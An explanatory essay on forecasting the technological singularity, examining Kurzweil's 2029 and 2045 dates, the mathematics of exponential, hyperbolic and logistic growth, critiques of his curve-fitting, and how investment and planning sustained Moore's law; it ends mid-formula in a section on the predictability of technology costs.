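# Whether the timing of a technological singularity follows technological or social trends

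## What a singularity forecast claims, and the curves it uses

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which change becomes so fast that people can no longer use past experience to predict what will happen. Most writers who expect one tie it to machines that surpass human intelligence, though some apply the word to technological change in general, or to human history as a whole. Several have given dates. Ray Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation for world population that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

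Forecasters arrive at dates like these by fitting a curve to a series of past measurements and finding the year in which the curve reaches some critical value. Some of the series are technological trends, which measure what machines can do or what they cost (computations per dollar, for example). Others are social trends, which measure a society as a whole, such as its population or economic output.

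People disagree about which trend, if any, reliably predicts when a singularity would happen. They also disagree about whether the technology itself or social factors such as investment, institutions and political decisions would do more to shape it. Answering one question does not settle the other.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

In *John von Neumann*, an account of the mathematician's life and work, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and "changes in the mode of human life", which together seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam's sentence covers both technology and society, but it doesn't mention thinking machines or give a date.

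The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He fitted no curve, and he described his conclusions as primarily his own opinions.

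In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, which had followed a steady curve of improvement for decades. He relied largely on that curve in expecting greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty, so he gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, whereas he thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind.

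### Three meanings of the word

Later writers use "singularity" more loosely. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings and picked out three main groups. The first is accelerating change, in which technology advances exponentially or faster and drives change in the economy and society. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this view. The second is an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop that Good described. The third is a limit to prediction, where change is so rapid, or the new minds so far beyond ours, that we cannot predict what comes next from present knowledge. Vinge wrote of a point "where our models must be discarded".

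Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), argued that the modest versions of these ideas support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends today's rate of hardware improvement to 2099, well past the arrival of machines smarter than people, is assuming that the future stays predictable and that the smarter machines do nothing to speed up hardware design.

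These differences matter for dating a singularity because extrapolation requires a process that is already under way. Of the three meanings, only accelerating change has to be such a process. Sandberg judges that historical data can probably neither support nor refute the other two. Dating an intelligence explosion from a curve therefore requires the extra assumption that the explosion starts when the curve passes a particular level. One of the six remaining meanings, the moment when growth is fastest and begins to slow, is close to the opposite of a runaway.

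### Why timing and shaping come apart

A data series can predict when an event will happen without causing it. Population might predict the date of a singularity well because more people produce more inventions. The date would then come from a social trend, even though technology was much of the cause. Or a hardware curve might hold for decades only because firms keep paying to extend it.

Early writers already mixed technological and social factors. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much. Yet he doubted that anyone would invest more than 100 million pounds in building one, and thought even that sum would be hard to raise before the machine existed. Vinge dated the event by hardware but explained it largely by competition.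 He argued that even if every government feared the outcome, the economic and military advantage of each step in automation would keep the work going, and a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else succeeded first.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also thought the most likely obstacle to a singularity was disinclination, meaning that people might choose not to bring it about, though he did not think this very likely. These claims all concern what people will pay for, compete over or refuse. None of the three writers based them on measurements over time, so they are much less useful for predicting when a singularity would happen than for explaining why it might or might not.

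### Three growth curves

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If x is the quantity and r the rate, then

dx/dt = rx, which gives x(t) = x₀eʳᵗ,

where x₀ is the starting value. The logarithm of x rises in a straight line, and the time it takes x to double never changes. However far ahead one looks, the formula gives a finite number. It has no date at which anything special happens.

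A forecaster who uses an exponential must therefore add a threshold, and the threshold can matter more than the curve. Vinge reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop put the largest computers within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain, while others conjectured that the gap might be as wide as a factor of ten billion. Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, gives the usual rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every 18 months. At that rate, computers would close the smaller gap in 15 years, by 2007, and the larger in 50, by 2042.

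Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adds that the shape of the curve depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Intelligence that grows exponentially on one scale grows in a straight line if we measure its logarithm, and nobody has shown which scale is right.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with the quantity. The simplest case is

dx/dt = kx².

Dividing both sides by x² gives (1/x²)(dx/dt) = k. The left-hand side is the rate of change of −1/x, so 1/x falls in a straight line:

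1/x(t) = 1/x₀ − kt, or x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t).

The straight line reaches zero at T = 1/(kx₀), the blow-up date, when x becomes infinite. Because kx₀ is the percentage growth rate at the start, the time remaining is one divided by the current growth rate. A hyperbola now growing by 2% a year has 50 years left. If the true rate were 1.8% or 2.2%, it would have about 56 or 45 years left, so a small error in measuring growth shifts the date by about five years.

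On this hyperbola, the first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Hutter quotes an argument by Yudkowsky with the same structure. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a literal infinity, but thinks computers are so far from the physical limits that the result could still look like one.

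A growth curve reaches infinity in a finite time only if its doubling times shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Sandberg sets out the general case, dx/dt = gxᵠ. Growth is exponential if φ is 1, and x reaches infinity in a finite time if φ is above 1. The date depends heavily on φ. If growth starts at 2% a year, x reaches infinity after 50 years when φ is 2 and after 500 years when φ is 1.1. Forecasters have to estimate φ from noisy historical data.

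No real population or economy becomes infinite, so a blow-up date cannot be a literal prediction. Sandberg defends such models on the grounds that a formula can describe growth well until some factor it left out takes over. The blow-up date marks the time by which that must have happened. On this reading, the hyperbola forecasts a change of regime but not its kind, which might be a takeoff, a collapse or a gentle slowdown.

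Logistic growth, the S-curve, has the slowdown built in:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K).

K is the ceiling. While x is small the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when x reaches half of K, and after this midpoint it fades. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) gives the solution as

x(t) = Kx₀eʳᵗ/(K − x₀ + x₀eʳᵗ),

and notes that the exponential is the special case in which K becomes arbitrarily large. An exponential forecast amounts to a bet that the ceiling, if there is one, is too far away to matter yet.

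### How little the early data separate them

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially grow by 2% a year. One follows the hyperbola above, one an exponential, and one a logistic curve with a ceiling of 4.

| Years elapsed | Hyperbola | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 2.23 | 1.97 |
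| 49 | 50.00 | 2.66 | 2.21 |

After ten years the highest and lowest of the three curves differ by about 3%, which is less than the error in many historical series. By then the hyperbola is a fifth of the way to the date when it becomes infinite, while the logistic will never pass 4. Growth rates distinguish the curves a little sooner. At year ten they are 2.5% a year for the hyperbola, 2% for the exponential and 1.9% for the logistic, but year-to-year noise can easily hide a difference of half a percentage point. By year 25 the hyperbola is well above the other two, but the exponential and the logistic are still only 5% apart, and the logistic does not reach its midpoint until year 41.

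Statisticians have met this problem in many fields. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) warns that fitting an S-curve to early data yields only "spurious certainty" if the data carry no information about the curve's midpoint and ceiling. In the paper's example, the first buyers of a new product are all enthusiasts. If they behave differently from everyone else, their purchases can't be used to predict where sales will level off. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, cites the view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the midpoint. It adds that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, especially when the data are noisy. People who fit S-curves are therefore prone to predict the end of growth too soon, much as people who fit hyperbolas are prone to predict a blow-up.

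METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. It found that this length has grown exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data and put its midpoint in the past, at 6 June 2025. They conceded that the data alone could not rule out either curve. Later data have so far favoured the exponential. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises METR's chart, but reproduces it with models up to May 2026 and still describes an exponential increase.

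### What would make a forecast reliable

A forecast can be checked only if it specifies a measurable quantity, such as world population. A forecast of "technological change" must also specify how to measure that change and what value would count as a singularity. If any departure from a hyperbolic curve near its blow-up date counts as the predicted change of regime, the forecast cannot fail, so its success is not evidence for it.

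A forecast also needs an error range that covers doubt about the shape of the curve as well as its parameters. In the worked example, someone who assumed a hyperbola and measured growth to within 10% would report a blow-up in roughly 45 to 56 years. That whole range would be wrong if the quantity followed the logistic curve, which levels off instead of blowing up.

A forecast can also be checked against what happened. Some dates have already passed, as with Good's forecast for the twentieth century, but he claimed little better than even odds, so one miss counts only modestly against it. For dates still ahead, the best substitute is a hindcast, which applies the method to only the earlier part of the data and compares the result with what happened later. A close fit to data the forecaster has already seen is a much weaker test, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their fit is of this kind.

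*A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) recounts that Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve, or S-curve, to the United States census from 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population could not exceed 197 million. He had 120 years of good data on a quantity that officials count directly, yet the census counted more than 203 million people in 1970 and 331 million in 2020. Vinge had far less evidence in 1993, but he did give a range of dates, ending in 2030. He also described what would show the forecast had failed, namely hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s and no machine ever "waking up".

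## Kurzweil's forecast from computing power: 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who has worked with computers since 1960. His inventions, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts, range from electronic synthesizers to early text recognition software. He defines the singularity as a time when technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. Like Vinge, he bases its date largely on improvements in hardware. He also proposes a general law to explain why hardware should keep improving, and he gives a figure for nearly every step from cheaper computing to a singularity in 2045.

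### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological progress speeds up because people use the best methods from one stage to create the next, as when engineers design new chips on existing computers. He thinks biological evolution worked the same way and treats technology as its continuation.

Any single method eventually runs out of room for improvement, so its performance follows an S-curve. Kurzweil argues that a successor takes over before progress stalls, and that the whole chain of S-curves grows exponentially or faster. His main example is computing, which moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of these. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to continue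 the trend.

Kurzweil tested the idea by plotting the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The line curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, so growth was faster than exponential. The doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and one year by 2001. This is good evidence that new computing technologies have so far replaced older ones soon enough to sustain growth, but weaker evidence that they always will.

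Kurzweil set out the mathematics in an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. More knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW.

This is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, which he also takes to grow exponentially, as N = neᵍᵗ. Knowledge now grows in proportion to both N and V:

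dW/dt = bNV = (abneᵍᵗ)W.

The term in brackets is the percentage growth rate of knowledge, and it rises exponentially too. The solution is a double exponential,

W = C exp[(abn/g)eᵍᵗ],

where C is a constant. In this version of the model, the acceleration comes entirely from N. If spending stopped growing, N would be constant and the model would give an ordinary exponential again. So the best-known forecast from a technological trend has a social trend built into it. Kurzweil also derives a double exponential from a network effect, in which knowledge becomes more useful as more of it accumulates, but he gives no separate measurement of that effect.

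Kurzweil also considered hyperbolic growth but rejected it, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because he thought a double exponential matched the data. His curve therefore doesn't reach infinity at any finite date, so he has to choose a threshold to date the singularity.

### How he gets to 2029 and 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that a computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do the work of a human brain. Some estimates were 100 times lower, and his own figure for simulating every neuron in detail was 1,000 times higher. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020, although the formula in his appendix gives 2023.

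Kurzweil thought human-level AI would need software as well as hardware, and that researchers would get the software by studying how the brain works and using its methods in machines. He reported that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and he expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. The hardware and software for human-level AI would then be in place by the end of the decade, hence the 2029 date. He expected the brain models to come after the hardware, so the date depends at least as much on neuroscience as on the price of computing.

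The 2045 date has a separate derivation. The research project AI Impacts reconstructs it in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines therefore provide

(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil estimates the capacity of all human brains together at 10²⁶ calculations per second, based on ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each. He doesn't count the point when $1 trillion buys that much computing as a singularity, because he thinks the change would not yet be profound enough. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and $1 trillion to buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

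AI Impacts questions the choice of a billion. A year in which people build as much computing capacity as all human brains contain could already be extremely disruptive, and the argument does not show why the disruption would require a billion times more. That factor delays the predicted singularity by more than a decade. It also requires about 30 doublings between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, or roughly one every six months. Even the formula in Kurzweil's appendix gives slightly slower growth, reaching 10²⁶ for $1,000 in about 2049.

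### What changed in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates but describes the singularity differently. In 2005 he called the merger of people with their technology a precursor to the singularity, which would come when machines redesigned themselves too quickly for people to follow. In the 2024 book the merger itself is the singularity, in which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and become millions of times more intelligent. He also stresses that "singularity" is a metaphor and that rates of change will not become infinite.

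Kurzweil writes that the forecast is on schedule. He reports that, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book came out. That is one doubling about every 16 months. But his 2005 formula implies growth of about 220,000 times over those 18 years, so the actual increase was about a twentieth of the forecast.

The effect on the dates can be large. If the formula was right about the level in 2005 and computing continues to double every 16 months, $1,000 will buy the equivalent of one human brain in about 2029. That is six years later than forecast, but still in time for Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029. The same amount will buy the equivalent of all human brains in about 2073. Hardware progress would have to speed up a great deal to reach that level by the mid-2040s.

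### A close fit can still be the wrong curve

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, objects to how Kurzweil chose his curves. He notes that Kurzweil fitted an exponential to the output of the US economy and judged the fit by R², a measure of how closely two series move together. Almost any two series that rise steadily will have a high R². Modis gives the example of two straight lines, one nearly vertical and the other nearly flat. They correlate perfectly, with an R² of 1, yet neither describes the other well.

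Modis used chi-square to compare how well the curves fit the data. It adds up the gaps between a curve and the data, so a lower score means a better fit. An S-curve scored 1,112 and the exponential scored 3,250. He concluded that US growth would slow from 2013 and could not contribute to a singularity around 2045.

Modis is right about R². His broader claim is that every exponential soon turns out to be an S-curve, but the ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate in advance, as Pearl found with the US census. Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, but in 2024 Kurzweil wrote that smartphones and social media connected most of the world's population.

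Modis allowed for a new S-curve in internet use after about a decade of slow growth, which is close to Kurzweil's picture. But they disagree about the chain of S-curves as a whole. Modis thinks the chain also follows an S-curve and will level off before anything alarming happens, while Kurzweil places the limit long after the singularity. If the limit is still far away, past data can't show which of them is right.

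### From hardware to intelligence

Even an exact hardware forecast would not be enough to predict when machines will be intelligent. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs new insights. People predict grind fairly well but are bad at predicting insights, which is why mathematicians seldom say when someone will solve a famous problem. Armstrong and Sotala argue that a forecast of the form "Moore's law, hence AI" works only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is necessary, and that forecasters often skip this step.

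Kurzweil expected brain research to supply the insights needed for the software. But, as AI Impacts points out, he argued only that this research was advancing quickly. He did not measure how much of it remained or compare its pace with that of hardware, so we can't tell from his argument whether the software would be ready in time.

AI developed differently from how Kurzweil expected. The systems he cites as progress in 2024, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and are not copies of the brain. He attributes this progress to new algorithms and large amounts of data. Cheap computing still mattered, because training on so much data would otherwise have been unaffordable. This supports his general view that AI would improve as computing became cheaper, but not the reasoning that led him to predict the late 2020s.

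### From intelligence to progress in every field

Kurzweil's forecast depends on AI and computing speeding up everything else. He argues that everything of importance will eventually become information technology, and so will improve at the same kind of rate as computing. His leading example is biology, where scientists took 14 years to sequence HIV but only 31 days to sequence the SARS virus.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann thinks this forecast takes a trend from one field and applies it to others without justification. One of his examples is devices that make many measurements from a single drop of blood. They produce a lot of data, but doctors can't do much with it until pathology, physiology and other fields advance too. Another is devices that let people send signals to a computer from their brains. The rate rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002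 to 40 in 2006, and a simple extrapolation would have reached the speed of speech by 2020, but it leaves out the intense concentration that users need to send each bit.

DNA sequencing shows the same gap. According to Kurzweil, the cost of sequencing a person's genome had fallen by about 99.997% by 2024. The treatment of disease has improved far less. An advanced AI might close the gap by doing the missing biological research itself, but the falling cost of sequencing is not evidence that it could.

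Sharov and Gordon (2013) object in *Life Before Earth* that the progress of civilisation should not be judged by one fast technology, because economies deliberately send resources to whichever industries are holding everything else back. Those industries grow quickly for a while and then stop being the bottleneck. As broader measures, they use scientific publications, which doubled about every 15 years from 1900 to 1960, and patents, which double about every 25 years. They conclude that the "functional complexity" of civilisation, roughly the range of things it can do, doubles about every 20 years. That is around 20 times slower than the leading technologies.

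Over the 40 years from 2005 to 2045, something that doubles every 20 years becomes four times as large, while something that doubles every year becomes about a trillion times as large.

Counts of papers and patents are crude measures because they give a trivial patent the same weight as a major one. Kurzweil could also reply that intelligence differs from other technologies because it helps remove every bottleneck. Sharov and Gordon describe a long acceleration themselves: the doubling time of complexity fell from 376 million years for genomes to about 3 million years for human brains and 20 years for modern civilisation. They therefore need to explain why it should stop falling now. Their reasons are mostly social: shrinking populations in developed countries, unemployment, environmental problems and the threat of war. They do not estimate how much any of these would slow growth.

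### From progress to social transformation

Kurzweil also claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The arithmetic is roughly right. If the rate doubles smoothly every ten years, the total is about 15,000 years, and counting each decade at its closing rate gives about 20,000. But nobody can measure a "year of progress", so there is no agreed way to check Kurzweil's predictions of twenty years' worth between 2000 and 2014 and another twenty in the following seven years.

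Nordmann tries to check it against everyday life. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% over the same years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have made much less difference. He attributes the steep rise in productivity since 1750 largely to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, and says this is not the same as technological progress.

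Readers of the article commented that Nordmann had chosen his inventions selectively. One listed dozens of later changes, from container shipping to medical scanners. Another argued that the social effects of a technology can lag behind its growth. Nordmann also compared his grandmother's whole life with his own first 52 years, which may exaggerate the contrast. His evidence shows why faster computers are a poor measure of how much people's lives have changed, though it doesn't show that invention has slowed.

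The lag also matters for the forecast. Kurzweil expected poverty to end once machines could make almost anything from cheap raw materials. Even if engineers built such machines, people would still need access to them, and we can't use the price of computing or the intelligence of machines to predict how soon they would get it.

### How his earlier predictions turned out

In 2010, Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, which gave him a score of 86%. In 2013, volunteers from the online forum LessWrong graded his predictions for 2009 on a scale from true to false and judged fewer than half to be true or mostly true.

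Part of the difficulty is that a prediction can be right about a device but wrong about how widely people will use it. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 computers would "disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses would project images directly onto the retina. A working prototype would show that such devices were possible, but computers would disappear only if most people switched to them. The table gives some of his other dated predictions.

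| Prediction | What it concerns | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010 | Device | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| Computing power per dollar doubles about every year | Device | It doubled about every 16 months from 2005 to 2023 |
| Tabletop machines make almost any product in the 2020s | Device | Not so far |
| Researchers have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s | Science | No |
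| Biotechnology can overcome most major diseases in the 2010s | Medical use | No |

In this small selection of forecasts, Kurzweil did best on the speed and cost of computers. He did much worse on forecasts that also required a scientific breakthrough or a new kind of manufacturing, or that depended on what doctors and customers did with the technology. His good record on hardware is therefore weak evidence that his forecasts for society will be accurate.

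Other people's AI forecasts have not been reliable either. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected the predictions, and Armstrong reduced each to a single date. Experts often disagreed by 50 years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts predicted better than non-experts, and suggested that a lack of feedback was one reason. They did not find support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die.

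In 2005, Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 24 years away, inside the popular range. But he had already given it in 1999, when it was 30 years away, and he has not moved it since. He also broke his forecast into steps and made predictions along the way. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this because other people can check those predictions.

### The 2029 date in late 2026

Human-level AI by 2029, now about three years away, looks much more plausible than it did to Kurzweil's critics in 2005. One reason is that METR's measure of AI performance on software tasks was still rising exponentially in May 2026. But software is only one kind of work, and a system that succeeds at it may not match people at everything else.

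Whether the 2029 forecast comes true will also depend on the test. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing with it by text could not tell it from a person. A machine could pass and still be unable to run a laboratory or learn a new job as well as people do. According to the cover of the 2024 book, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade. That standard is much harder to meet and has no agreed measure.

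If AI reaches human level by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve a lot of credit for a date he first gave thirty years earlier. The case for 2045 would improve less, because it would still require computing per dollar to grow much faster than he reported in 2024, and a reason to think that society changes when computing capacity reaches a billion times that of all human brains.

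## Moore's law: how investment and planning sustained a hardware trend

Kurzweil's dates depend on computing power continuing to get cheaper. Since the 1960s it has done so largely because the number of transistors on a chip has kept doubling, a technological trend known as Moore's law. But people had to pay for every doubling, and each one has taken more researchers than the one before.

### What Moore observed

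Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He argued that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon over more of them, but also makes a defect more likely to ruin the chip. At any given time, therefore, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each one. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965.

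The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year. Moore drew this trend line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He saw no reason why the rate should change much for at least ten years, which would mean 65,000 components per chip by 1975. He thought manufacturers could raise the share of working chips as far as was economically justified without new basic research. "Only the engineering effort is needed," he wrote. So Moore was already assuming, in the first version of his law, that firms would find this effort worthwhile.

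By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel and his forecast had largely come true. In a talk that year, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he split the growth since the first planar transistor of 1959 into three factors:

20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × 100 (cleverer design) ≈ 65,000.

Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer. But designers had nearly run out of wasted space to remove, and he thought they could gain at most another factor of four this way. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. This fits his figures, since larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a doubling about every 1.7 years.

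The growth in components per chip looks smoother in hindsight than it did at the time. In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) explains that Moore had expected a new kind of memory chip to sustain the old pace for a few more years. The chip failed because it was too sensitive to natural background radiation, and growth slowed almost immediately. Moore was right about the new rate, but chips had fewer components than he had predicted. His 1975 graph also had no points for 1965 to 1968, because no product in those years came close to the limit of what manufacturers could make. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in two widely read articles without this qualification.

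Mollick also measured the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months. None of the authors he spoke to could trace the popular figure of 18 months to its source. Over twenty years, doubling every 18 months produces about 10,000-fold growth, compared with 600-fold for doubling every 26 months. A forecaster who relies on "Moore's law" therefore has to specify what is doubling and how fast.

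### How the forecast became a target

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, argues that trends like this one last partly because engineers believe they will last. His main example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years, and used such estimates to decide how fast their next machine had to be. The designer of the ETA 10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he had set out to make it ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert had told the designer to expect a fourfold improvement from better components, so he used several processors at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5.

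The shared estimate also discouraged designers from aiming for more speed. A faster machine would have been riskier and more expensive, and few customers would pay more than $20 million. MacKenzie concludes that such a trend is a kind of institution, which continues because people base their plans on it and have an interest in keeping it going.

In the 1990s the American chip industry began publishing joint roadmaps, and firms in Europe and Asia later joined in. The roadmaps set out how small the features on a chip should be in each future year and which problems engineers had to solve by then. A new generation of chips needs new machines and materials from many suppliers, who have to start work years ahead. The common timetable let each supplier invest, expecting that the others would be ready too. Moore came to see his law as something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather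 than just recording its progress", as Bits&Chips quotes him in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

Firms that fell behind the timetable lost market share to competitors. Mollick gives the example of the 64K memory chip, around 1980. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government had paid about $250 million, or 40% of the cost, of a joint research programme by five electronics companies. American firms tried to build next-generation techniques into their 64K chips and ran into delays. The Japanese firms improved their existing designs instead, and reached the market almost two years earlier. Mollick argues that before foreign competition, the American delays would only have postponed the whole generation of chips. By 1983 Japanese firms had three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory.

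Expectation can't explain much of the trend's first decade, when growth was fastest. Moore told Mollick that even in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning a business around his forecast. MacKenzie doesn't claim that belief is enough to sustain a trend. He points out that many widely held predictions about technology turn out to be false, and that the physical world helps determine which trends people can sustain. His argument more convincingly explains why the pace was so regular after about 1980, when firms shared a target and could lose customers to rivals if they missed it.

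### Each doubling takes more researchers

If chip making had a momentum of its own, a constant number of researchers should be able to keep density doubling. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by treating growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* accepted that progress had continued at its usual rate and examined how much research this required, as the blog Nintil explains. It estimated the number of researchers from firms' research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Keeping chip density doubling every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity has therefore fallen by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

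A simple model shows what would happen if the number of researchers stopped growing. Let A be chip density and S the number of researchers, and suppose that progress gets harder as density rises, so that

growth rate of A = cS/Aᵝ,

where c and β are constants. A doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year. To hold that rate steady, S has to grow as fast as Aᵝ, which means at β times 35%. It has actually grown by about 7% a year, so β is about 0.2. If S then stays fixed, the solution is

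A(t) = A₀(1 + 0.07t)⁵.

After 20 years, density would be about 80 times its starting level, compared with about 1,000 times on the old trend. The next doubling would take around five years. Density would keep growing, but no longer exponentially. If the number of researchers kept growing, but at half its old rate, density would eventually grow at half its old rate too.

In the chip industry, an 18-fold increase in researchers was only enough to keep progress exponential, whereas in Kurzweil's model, growing resources make progress faster than exponential.

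There are two reasons for caution. Bloom and colleagues count all the researchers firms employed, which may be more than the work required, because competing firms often solve the same problem separately. They also measure productivity by percentage growth, although a researcher today helps add far more transistors to a chip than one did in 1971, when a chip had only a few thousand. Percentage growth is still the right measure for judging an exponential forecast, because the forecaster assumes it will stay constant.

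### How well people can forecast the cost of a technology

The best evidence for extrapolation comes from hindcasts. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. It runs a hindcast from each year in turn and measures the error.

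Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas for forecasting costs. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft. It says that cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. A formula combining both laws fitted past data well but made large errors on new data, so they dropped it from the final comparison.

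They also found that many other technologies, including brewing, improve exponentially, though more slowly than information technology. This counts against a purely sociological explanation of Moore's law, because brewers had no well-known trend to keep up with.

The errors grow with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, but with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the upper end was barely lower than for 2020.

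Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain why this happens. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock is permanent, because the next year's change starts from wherever the last one ended. A forecast τ years ahead therefore misses τ future shocks, which add K²τ to the variance of the error. The forecaster must also estimate μ from m past years, and any mistake in it counts again in every year of the forecast. This adds K²τ²/m, so the standard deviation of the error is

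K√(τ + τ²/m).

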